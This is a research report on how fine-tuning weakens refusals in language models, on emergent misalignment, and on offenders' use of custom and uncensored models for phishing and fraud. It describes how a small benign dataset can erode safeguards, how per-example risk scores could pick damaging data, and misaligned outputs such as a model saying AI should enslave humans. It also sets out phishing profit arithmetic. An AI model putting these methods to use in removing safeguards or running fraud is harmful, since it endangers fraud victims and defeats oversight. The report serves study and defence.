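Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained 138 versions of eight open-weight chat models on harmless public datasets. Each adapter run used 1,600 examples, about as many as an ordinary customer might supply. They sent every version 288 harmful requests and had an AI judge decide whether it complied. Compliance rose by at least ten percentage points, their threshold for weakened refusals, in 84 of the 138 versions.

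| Model and method | Complied before | Versions with weakened refusals | Complied after, in those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, adapter | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Ministral 8B, adapter | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Qwen3 8B, adapter | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% |
| Gemma 3 12B, adapter | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| OLMo 2 13B, adapter | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3 14B, adapter | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% |
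| Qwen3 30B-A3B, adapter | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% |
| Qwen3 32B, adapter | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 0.7% | 9 of 9 | 54–84% |
| Qwen3 8B, full fine-tuning | 3.1% | 9 of 9 | 41–71% |

The kind of data mattered a great deal. Excluding Qwen3 30B-A3B, whose design differs from the rest, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 adapter runs, by a median of 22 points. Dolly did so in 18 runs and a set of programming requests in 15. Maths problems and medical exam questions did little damage, except that the maths problems raised OLMo 2's compliance by 23 to 35 points. The retailer's emails contain open-ended requests and helpful replies, so they resemble Alpaca more than exam questions, and the retailer's result will probably be among the worse ones.

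Fewer than 1,600 examples may be enough to weaken a model's safeguards. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training on 100 harmless examples could raise the share of harmful answers from almost nothing to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. A customer that tests only how well the model does its intended task could easily miss the increase in harmful answers.

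Evidence on the newest closed models is limited because outside researchers can fine-tune only the models that developers make available for it. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the largest frontier model open to fine-tuning through OpenAI's public API was GPT-4.1, which is several generations old.

### Where the refusals go

Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations. The model might forget its safety training while it learns something else, or training it to be helpful might work against its training to be harmless.

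If forgetting meant losing the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the loss should appear in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Cao and colleagues built a probe, a simple classifier that reads these numbers, for each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

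The change appeared slightly later, at the last token before the model begins its answer. There, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, while the other versions kept 87%. Less separation remained in models whose compliance had risen more. This is good evidence against forgetting in the plain sense, but the probe was less accurate on requests from other sources, and it can't show whether a model uses the information it holds.

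Guo and colleagues came closer to testing the cause. In their fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance became even stronger. They then swapped activations between the safe model and the fine-tuned one while both processed the same harmful request, and found that the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase could halve the rate of harmful answers without any retraining, and a few safety examples restored the model's tendency to refuse. This easy recovery suggests that the model had not lost the underlying knowledge.

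They also offer a reason why refusals degrade more than other abilities. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, a measure of how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the weights had risen 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

Another explanation is that the model returns to its earlier behaviour. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called elasticity, in which the base model's original training data far outweighs its safety training, so further fine-tuning quickly makes the model revert. That would explain why the safeguards collapse so fast.

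In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary questions, once with the dataset's answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers weakened its safeguards far less. This complicates the idea that any further training is enough to bring the old behaviour back, because the source of the answers should then not matter so much. But a model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them would hardly change its weights, and the result could still be consistent with elasticity.

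Wang and colleagues trained a copy of a model on harmful material to find the direction in which its weights move as it becomes dangerous. Harmless fine-tuning steadily moved the weights in the same direction. In Qwen3 8B, the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights drifted quickly at first, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. A customer could therefore test an early checkpoint, find little wrong, and release a later one that is much less safe.

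These accounts are partly compatible. The best-supported claim is that fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise harmful requests but disrupts the step from recognition to refusal. It is still unclear why training on harmless text, such as text about sofas or spreadsheets, would have this effect.

### Scoring individual training examples

If some examples push the weights further in the dangerous direction than others, a provider could look for them before training. Wang and colleagues give each example *z* a risk score, which in simplified form is

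$$\text{risk}(z) = u(z)\cdot v_{\text{danger}} - u(z)\cdot v_{\text{safe}}$$

Here *u(z)* is the change one training step on the example would make to the weights, scaled to a standard length. The vector *v*<sub>danger</sub> points from the original model towards a copy trained on harmful answers, and *v*<sub>safe</sub> points towards a copy with extra safety training. Each product is large when its two vectors point in similar directions. An example therefore scores high if learning from it resembles learning from harmful answers, even if its text is harmless.

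To test the scores, the researchers drew five groups of 1,000 examples from Dolly, ranked from riskiest to safest, and trained Qwen3 8B on each group separately. The models gave harmful answers to 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the test requests. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 80% for the riskiest group to 5% for the safest. In ten of twelve combinations of model, dataset and danger direction, harmfulness fell with each safer group. Scores computed with Qwen3 8B also ranked the groups correctly for a version four times as large, so scoring data for the larger model would take less compute.

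This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, who found that random examples did about as much damage as selected ones. But they selected examples by how strongly each one's update conflicted with safety training. Wang and colleagues tried similar methods, which ranked the groups poorly. On Dolly, Qwen3 8B was safer after training on the group one of these methods ranked riskiest than on the group it ranked safest. So the examples probably do differ in risk, and conflict with safety training is a poor way to find the risky ones.

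Wang and colleagues trained on each group alone, so their main experiment doesn't show how much a customer would gain by removing the riskiest fifth of a mixed dataset. Computing the scores also requires access to the weights and two extra training runs, which a provider can manage more easily than most customers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the same ranking to choose damaging data.

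### What one safety test can tell

A safety test applies only to the model tested, and repeating the same training job can produce a noticeably different model. A starting number called the seed controls random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made every combination substantially more harmful, but the results varied by seed. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

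Part of that spread came from the test itself. At the usual settings, a model picks its words partly at random, so the same model got different scores when the researchers repeated the test. Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Making the word choice more random raised the Llama models' average harmfulness but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

Cao and colleagues removed the randomness from the answers, but results from the three seeds for each model and dataset still differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 cases, the choice of seed determined whether the model crossed the ten-point line.

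A single passing score is therefore weak evidence if it falls close to the provider's limit. It is also a poor predictor of the next training run's score, so if the retailer retrains after an erasure request, it should repeat its safety tests along with its leak tests. Training several versions and keeping the safest is reasonable, but that version's score may be partly due to luck. The retailer should test it again with different requests, using the settings that its staff or customers will use.

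### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026; main result first released in 2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Its output also included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman.

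On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The broad misbehaviour seen in models trained on insecure code differs from the loss of refusals. These models usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models deliberately trained to comply with such requests did not show the same misbehaviour. A model with this problem could pass a safety test made up only of harmful requests.

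Researchers dispute how often the effect occurs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) confirmed it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original team had picked its eight questions for their interesting answers. GPT-4o's rate was 20% on those questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

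Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the problem. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on subjects outside the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

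where *r* is the share of usable answers that show the behaviour. A rise from 20% to 60% gives a score of 0.5, because it covers half of the possible increase.

| Model | Average score | Deception score | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
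| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Matched training on good answers to the same prompts produced scores near zero, so the bad answers caused the effect. Some of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, since a less capable model also gives wrong answers. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may not mean that it is safer, because the model has an unusual design and the adapter left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers unchanged. Each combination had only one training run.

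Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects only in models with more than 200 billion weights, while Domingues and colleagues saw no clear link to size and got their highest score from a fairly small model. The training data probably explains much of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein relied mainly on insecure code. Domingues and colleagues used it as one of 13 datasets, and it produced an average rate of 0.00 across their models on the original eight questions. Insecure code seems to have little effect on smaller models, but other kinds of bad answers affect them strongly.

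Researchers also disagree about the cause. Betley and colleagues think the model responds to the intent implied by the training answers. When they changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, for example for teaching, training on the same code did not produce the broad misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning strengthens a bad character already present in the model. Consistent with that, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answer would become (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*).

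Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to excessive training. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about its task. Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early works in general, because their Qwen model was still improving at its task after the misalignment had begun. Zhang and colleagues likewise tried different training schedules and found none that taught the task equally well with less misalignment.

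*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but that most of the apparent improvement came from a difference in the length of the training answers. That sensitivity is a reason to distrust any single rate, but it doesn't explain away the GPT-4o result, which a separate team reproduced with its own questions.

Few honest customers would train a model on sabotaged code, but many archives contain bad answers. Betley and colleagues cite research in which training on incorrect answers written by people also caused broad misalignment, though the misalignment was closely associated with incoherent output. If the retailer's old emails include a year of wrong advice about refunds, the retailer should remove those emails before training. It should also check the finished model for dishonest answers to harmless questions.

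## What is known about custom models used for spam and fraud?

Offenders use language models heavily, but there is little evidence that they pay anyone to train custom ones. Most documented cases involve a commercial model that nobody had retrained, or an open-weight model whose safeguards someone else had already removed. The main experiments on AI-written phishing (messages that trick people into clicking a link, paying or giving up a password) also used ordinary models.

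Much of this evidence comes from AI companies, which can see only what happens on their own services. A fraudster who fine-tunes and runs a model on a rented machine may never appear in any report, so fraud with custom models may be more common than the few reported cases suggest.

### What an offender could gain

The most obvious attraction of a custom model to fraudsters is that it can imitate someone's writing style. In business email compromise, an offender poses as a director or supplier to get a payment sent to the wrong account, and a message in the wrong voice could give the fraud away. Fine-tuning teaches style well, and in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment with novelists it worked far better than prompting.

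The prompted models in that experiment had only twenty sample passages to work from, and current models can read far more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement. Its operators used prompting, not fine-tuning, to have Claude read about 8,400 of one activist's Telegram posts, copy his writing style and hold political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise that an AI was involved, although nobody measured how good the imitation was. A payment request is also only a few lines long, so it gives an imitator fewer chances to make a mistake than a page of fiction does.

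The right facts may matter more than writing style in a phishing message, and an offender can put facts such as a colleague's name or a project title into a prompt without training a model. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) examines which workplace details make an AI-written phishing message more believable. Its participants knew the messages were simulated, so it measures their judgement rather than how often they would have clicked.

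Fine-tuning may also make it cheaper to produce messages in bulk, because a small model trained for one kind of message may do the work of a larger one. An offender can run the small model on private hardware, so no company can cut off access. Fine-tuning also tends to make a model less likely to refuse requests, but offenders rarely need to do that themselves.

### Uncensored models and the WormGPT name

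Anyone can download a model that someone else has already altered to stop it refusing requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) analysed 8,608 repositories of open-weight models that people had altered to weaken their safeguards, and tested 20 of the altered models. Unaltered models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and the altered ones complied with far more. In 2026 the security company ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, whose publishers had labelled them "uncensored" or something similar. The two counts used different rules, so the lower figure for 2026 doesn't show that the number of such models fell.

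Some publishers make these models by fine-tuning and others by editing the weights directly. Either way, thousands of people can use one person's work. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly run such models behind the services they sell. Security researchers at Cisco Talos describe criminals using uncensored models, models designed by other criminals, and legitimate models whose safeguards they have bypassed.

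WormGPT, the best-known criminal product, appeared on a hacking forum in mid-2023 and ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 with six billion parameters. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* identifies the developer as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. He reportedly trained it on data about malware, but he kept the dataset secret, so outsiders could not check how much he had trained it or whether the training helped. There is no sign that he used a commercial fine-tuning provider. Subscriptions cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, according to Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025), and the product closed within months.

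Other sellers kept using the WormGPT name, including a forum user called "keanu", who in February 2025 advertised a version that worked through a Telegram chatbot. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, found that it was xAI's Grok with new standing instructions. He traced a second product to Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. CyberScoop reports that both wrote phishing emails and password-stealing code on request. Simonovich thinks that some sellers also fine-tune models on criminal material, which is plausible for Mixtral because its weights are open. But the published evidence for these two products is about their instructions and doesn't show that anyone retrained the models.

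Cato Networks (2025) also investigated Nytheon AI, a criminal platform that offers a choice of models. Its operators had assembled existing open-weight models and packaged them for easy use. The largest, with 18.4 billion weights, descended from Meta's Llama 3.2, and its name on Hugging Face included the word "Uncensored". Somebody had altered that model, but the operators apparently just downloaded it. Buyers of these products may believe they are paying for a model specially trained for crime, when they are paying for convenient access to existing models.

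### Two operators who wanted their own training

The clearest case of deliberate fine-tuning was a stunt rather than a fraud. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI research, fine-tuned GPT-J, a modest model, on more than three years of posts from a notoriously offensive board on the website 4chan. He let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post on the same board, where it wrote about 15,000 messages in a day. It passed as a member of the community for a while, but some users became suspicious, partly because so many posts came from one apparent location. Kilcher published the weights, and Hugging Face later blocked downloads. Because he had trained the model himself, there was no provider that could have questioned him about its purpose.

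CopyCop is a Russian influence network that publishes fake local news. The security company Recorded Future reported in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) that the network rewrote articles from real news organisations to give them a political slant. The company's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reported that the network had set up more than 300 websites that year by September. Recorded Future believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence.

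Dougan explained why he wanted a custom model at a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, where he complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He also said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on, and he mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. Recorded Future doesn't establish that TASS supplied the articles or that Dougan trained anything on them.

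The network probably runs an uncensored Llama 3 model on its own servers. Recorded Future names two candidates, both of which other people had fine-tuned and published. The evidence for these two is weak, consisting of Dougan's description, the models' popularity, and a knowledge cutoff date that the model had printed in a published article. The evidence for self-hosting is better. A French television interview with Dougan showed a script that called software for running models locally, and investigators found a login page for such a system on a site linked to him.

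Self-hosting seems to have lowered the quality of CopyCop's articles somewhat. Several were published with the model's own comments still in them, including statements that the source text was unclear. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, and found signs that the operators struggled to get text in the format they needed. Good fine-tuning on a few hundred correctly formatted articles could fix that kind of fault. If the operators did train the model on TASS's text, that doesn't seem to have taught it to produce articles without these faults.

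### Romance scams, news sites and reviews

The largest recent operations used unmodified commercial models. In one that Anthropic stopped, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the available partners. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 fake personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 real people, or roughly 94 each. Viewed alone, each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. The studio also paid people to take video calls, and a smaller model from another company suggested their replies. It bought access to Claude through unauthorised resellers.

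OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers combined ChatGPT with an automated chatbot built on OpenAI's API, and their messages suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers another Cambodian network, which used ChatGPT to translate, invent personas and write to targets. OpenAI found signs that some workers there had been trafficked, and a gang that forces people to work for almost nothing has less to gain from automation than a firm that pays wages.

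OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that offenders were mostly adding AI to their existing ways of working. It also found them using several models for different parts of a job. In OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a large influence campaign that used locally deployed models, especially Chinese ones. This account is rare evidence of activity that OpenAI could not otherwise see, but it leaves unclear whether the models had been fine-tuned.

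Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. The agency changed its politics to suit each client. It kept the output consistent by specifying the format, length and number of links in every prompt, a result that honest customers often buy fine-tuning to achieve. Most of the articles attracted little visible attention.

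Commercial spam and political manipulation can use the same tools. A Kenyan operator had Claude write batches of 50 political tweets meant to look like spontaneous opinions, then used the same template to promote shops. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* includes a case of comment spamming, apparently from the Philippines.

Custom models are well suited to writing fake reviews because reviews are short and repetitive and real examples are easy to collect. In 2022 a team led by Joni Salminen fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and used it to write fake ones. People did little better than guessing at telling the fakes from real reviews, while a trained classifier caught nearly all of them. Fine-tuning was useful for this because GPT-2 could not reliably follow a written request. Today's models can write a believable review when asked, without fine-tuning. The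 FTC's case against the writing service Rytr concerned a general review-writing feature, not a model trained for one customer.

| Case | Model | Evidence of fine-tuning | Who trained it, and where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J | Reported, but never checked | Its developer; no provider known |
| "keanu" WormGPT, 2025 | Grok | None; new instructions | xAI's model, offered through Telegram |
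| Mixtral WormGPT | Mixtral | Possible but unproved | Unknown |
| Nytheon AI, 2025 | Several open-weight models | At least one altered model | Apparently other people; the operators packaged it |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | GPT-J | Yes | Yannic Kilcher |
| CopyCop, 2025 | Probably an uncensored Llama 3 | Yes, before CopyCop got it; later tuning unproved | The model's publishers; CopyCop's own servers |
| Dating apps, 2026 | Claude and smaller models | None reported | Anthropic's service, through resellers |
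| French agency's news sites | Claude | None reported | Anthropic's service |
| Cambodian scam networks, 2026 | ChatGPT; one also used the API | None reported | OpenAI's service |

None of these cases involves an offender who is known to have ordered a custom model from a fine-tuning provider.

### Phishing experiments

The most useful experiment compared AI-written emails with an expert's. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, and randomly assigned each to one of four kinds of email. They told participants to expect targeted marketing, not phishing. For the AI groups, a program searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an email from it.

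| Email | Personalisation | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | Slight | 12% |
| Written by human experts | One email for the whole group, about research jobs | 54% |
| Written by AI | A separate email for each person | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | A separate email for each person | 56% |

The AI emails clearly drew more clicks than the spam, but it is less certain that they matched the experts' emails, because the groups were so small. The percentages correspond to about 13 people clicking in the expert group and 14 in each AI group. With groups this small, the true difference between AI and expert emails could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the writing from that of the research, since the AI wrote to each person separately and the experts sent everyone the same message.

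*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a study at a large organisation, controlled its comparison more tightly. It matched GPT-4's emails with human ones on sender, subject, personalisation and urgency, so that any remaining difference would come mostly from the writing. It recorded whether recipients clicked and whether they then entered data. This study, too, prompted GPT-4 rather than training a custom model.

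Click rates depend heavily on who receives the message. In 2025, Heiding and the news agency Reuters sent chatbot-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. That is a fifth of the rate among the university group, although the two groups also received different emails.

Heiding and colleagues say they did not try fine-tuning. They didn't need it to write the emails because they had little trouble with the safeguards of the commercial models they used. They note that a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. Ordinary models were also improving quickly without fine-tuning. The researchers judged that 71% of the AI emails needed no changes in 2024, up from 25% of a comparable set in 2023.

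*PEEK* (2024) adds a further stage of training to Llama 3.1. The resulting system produced 63.4% more usable phishing samples than the pre-trained model but only 4.2% more than a version with ordinary fine-tuning, so most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. However, automatic scores decided which samples were usable, and nobody received the emails. The baseline was also a pre-trained open model rather than a strong commercial chatbot with good instructions, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning would help an offender who has access to such a chatbot.

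*Evaluating the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Identifying Phishing Attempts* (2024) raises the concern that offenders could tune models to copy the tone and format of legitimate messages, but it tests how well 15 models detect phishing. None of this work includes an experiment in which one group receives emails from a fine-tuned model and another from a well-prompted one, which would settle whether fine-tuning makes phishing more effective than prompting does.

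### What a million messages might earn

A simple calculation shows how much a cheaper or better model could be worth. For *N* messages,

$$\text{profit} = N\,(c\,q\,m - k)$$

where *c* is the share of recipients who click, *q* the share of those who then lose money, *m* the average amount taken and *k* the cost per message. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of researching and writing each AI email at 4 cents and of sending it at 1 cent. They set *m* at $136, an industry estimate. For *q* they had no data on fraud, so they borrowed the rates at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers, with a low value of 0.6%, a median of 2.35% and a high value of 7.9%.

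At an 11% response rate, as among the older volunteers, a million messages produce 110,000 clicks. At the median value of *q*, 2,585 people pay a total of about $352,000. The messages cost $50,000, which leaves $302,000. The 4-cent figure dates from 2024, and text of that quality is cheaper now, so the last column below assumes the text is free to show the most that any saving on it could achieve.

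| Recipients who click | Clicks that lead to a loss | Taken from victims | Profit at 4 cents for text | Profit with free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 2.35% | $352,000 | $302,000 | $342,000 |
| 11% | 0.6% | $90,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| 11% | 7.9% | $1,182,000 | $1,132,000 | $1,172,000 |
| 54% | 2.35% | $1,726,000 | $1,676,000 | $1,716,000 |
| 1% | 2.35% | $32,000 | −$18,000 | $22,000 |

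Profit depends most on the conversion rate *q*, which is also the least certain input. Moving *q* from its low value to its high one changes the profit by more than a million dollars, while making the text free adds $40,000 in every row. Cheaper text can turn a loss into a profit only when few people click. At the median *q*, the scheme breaks even at a response rate of about 1.6% if text costs 4 cents and 0.3% if it is free. That range could well matter for crude spam, which many people never see or open.

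A more persuasive model would be worth more than a cheaper one. Raising the response rate by a tenth, from 11% to 12.1%, would add about $35,000. The fine-tuning job that Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated cost a few hundred dollars, so even a small improvement would repay the training many times over. But no experiment with real recipients has shown such an improvement.

The example also leaves out labour. Heiding and colleagues allow one minute of human time for each AI email. A million messages would therefore take 16,667 hours, or $91,000 at the Russian average wage they use, which is more than twice the cost of the text. Someone also has to deal with replies. Sending the messages is another obstacle, since spam filters learn to block overused web domains. The researchers assume 100 emails per domain, so a million messages would need 10,000 domains.

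OpenAI's investigators reached a similar view from real cases. Some posts got tens of thousands of views while others written in the same batch got almost none, apparently depending on how popular the posting accounts were. In the Indonesian romance scam, targeted advertising seemed to bring in the victims.

### Fraud figures

Official statistics can't show how much custom models contribute to spam and fraud, because they barely cover the use of AI. The FBI first counted complaints that referred to AI in its 2025 figures. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. PPC Land reports 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses for all internet crime. Complaints that referred to AI therefore made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses.

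These shares depend on what victims noticed and wrote down. Someone who loses money to a well-written email usually doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI itself said the figures might be too low. They could also be too high in places, if victims only guessed that AI was involved. Complaints that mentioned AI involved an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. This doesn't mean AI doubled the losses, because about 71% of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, where victims tend to lose large sums anyway.

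Even a perfect count of AI-written messages would not show how many came from fine-tuned models rather than prompted ones, because the victim has only the text and either kind of model could have written it. Investigators need the offender's account, server or files to tell which was used. It is easier to record where a fraud began. ASIS International cites US figures of $2.1 billion in reported losses in 2025 from schemes that started on social media, including $794 million from schemes that started on Facebook.

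Among official sources, Europol, the EU's police agency, comes closest to describing custom models. Its 2026 assessment of internet crime says that criminals build or adapt language models to remove their restrictions. According to Piracy Monitor's *Europol*, the assessment adds that criminals can tailor models by "providing inputs that are most relevant and accurate". Those inputs could equally be training examples or documents pasted into a prompt.

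### How much does custom training matter?

There is a strong case that custom models matter little for ordinary scams. Prompting alone has been enough to run thousands of fake romances and write convincing phishing emails, and anyone who wants a model without refusals can download one. Some offenders don't pay for the models they use. Anthropic found a hacking group that ran attacks for about three weeks on a stolen API key, and someone with free access to a top model has little reason to train a small one.

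The opposing view is strongest when offenders want to keep a company from seeing what they do. Anthropic and OpenAI have closed many accounts, including 29 used by one Bangladeshi producer of fake news. Running a model privately avoids such closures, but it usually means accepting a smaller and more error-prone model, as CopyCop's published mistakes show. Fine-tuning is a cheap way to make a small model good at one narrow task, so its main value to offenders may be in making private models usable, more than in beating the best commercial ones.

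Fine-tuning might also help with the kind of fraud where imitating someone's writing convincingly is most profitable. The hackers in Anthropic's cases copied entire mailboxes, and a stolen mailbox is a ready-made training set, with thousands of examples of how one firm's staff write to each other and to suppliers. A prompt can hold some of those emails, but a fine-tuned model could learn from all of them and then write cheaply to every supplier. None of the cases above shows anyone doing this. But a single redirected invoice is often worth far more than the $136 in the example, so an offender would need very few successes to cover the cost of training.

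## How do providers check customers, datasets and finished models, and what do the checks miss?

A provider of custom models might ask customers who they are and what the model is for, screen the file they upload, control how the training runs, test the finished model, and monitor what it writes. The checks that large providers describe in public are mainly for violent, sexual and hateful text, so they may miss a stolen mailbox, which contains mostly polite emails about invoices.

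The same checks often stop honest customers whose work involves unpleasant text. A provider can apply all five checks only if it runs the training itself and hosts the finished model.

### Identity and stated purpose

An identity check ties an account to a real person or company. In 2025, OpenAI introduced one for organisations that want its more advanced models, which requires a government-issued identity document. These checks are most useful after something goes wrong, because a banned customer can't easily return under another name and investigators know where to start. They do little against people who use someone else's access. In Anthropic's reports, one hacking group used a stolen API key, and the dating-app studio bought its access from unauthorised resellers.

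Providers look less closely at what a model is for. A customer creating a fine-tuning job at OpenAI has to specify a base model, a training file and a training method, but not the model's purpose. Providers tend to ask about purpose when a customer wants fewer restrictions than usual. Microsoft lets approved organisations change the content filters on models they deploy, and OpenAI's *Safety checks* mentions a special access program for life-science work that needs a less restricted service. A customer who wants a model for "supplier correspondence" doesn't need special access, and a fraudster who sends false invoices could truthfully give the same description.

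OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning has unintentionally made its customer checks stricter. Under the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, only organisations that have used fine-tuning before can still start jobs, so every remaining customer has a history that OpenAI can examine.

### Screening the dataset

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a 2025 guide for customers tuning GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, describes an automatic filter that scores the customer's data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness before training starts. If any category exceeds a set severity threshold, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the category. Customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails this way.

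OpenAI also screens the file. Its error message says that the file contains "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or that it tries to create outputs that violate them. The wording implies that a few such examples are acceptable, but customers on OpenAI's forum have had to guess how many.

None of Microsoft's four categories covers fraud, spam, personal data or copyright, so a file of 2,000 false payment reminders would probably pass. A filter designed for fraud could catch crude scams, such as fake lottery wins and requests for gift cards, but probably not a phishing email that reads like a legitimate one. The text of an email also doesn't show whether the customer stole it.

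Determined attackers can get past sample-by-sample screening and other published defences, as Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*.

### Honest customers whose data fails

In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an academic reported that OpenAI had blocked an attempt to train GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse. The examples included some crude language, but OpenAI had allowed the same task with GPT-3.5. OpenAI's support team suggested removing the offending examples, but then the new model would not have been comparable with the old one. The researcher tried again with a public collection of tweets that other academics use as a benchmark, and OpenAI's system blocked that too. Other customers reported the same problem with examples for content moderation and with election campaign emails.

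In *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization*, a healthcare customer was training a model on scientific papers, and the filter flagged names and Google search results. In thomas11's *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a programmer described a $500 job in which OpenAI's system flagged harassment in training material for a specialised programming language. Support replied that OpenAI had never charged for the failed job.

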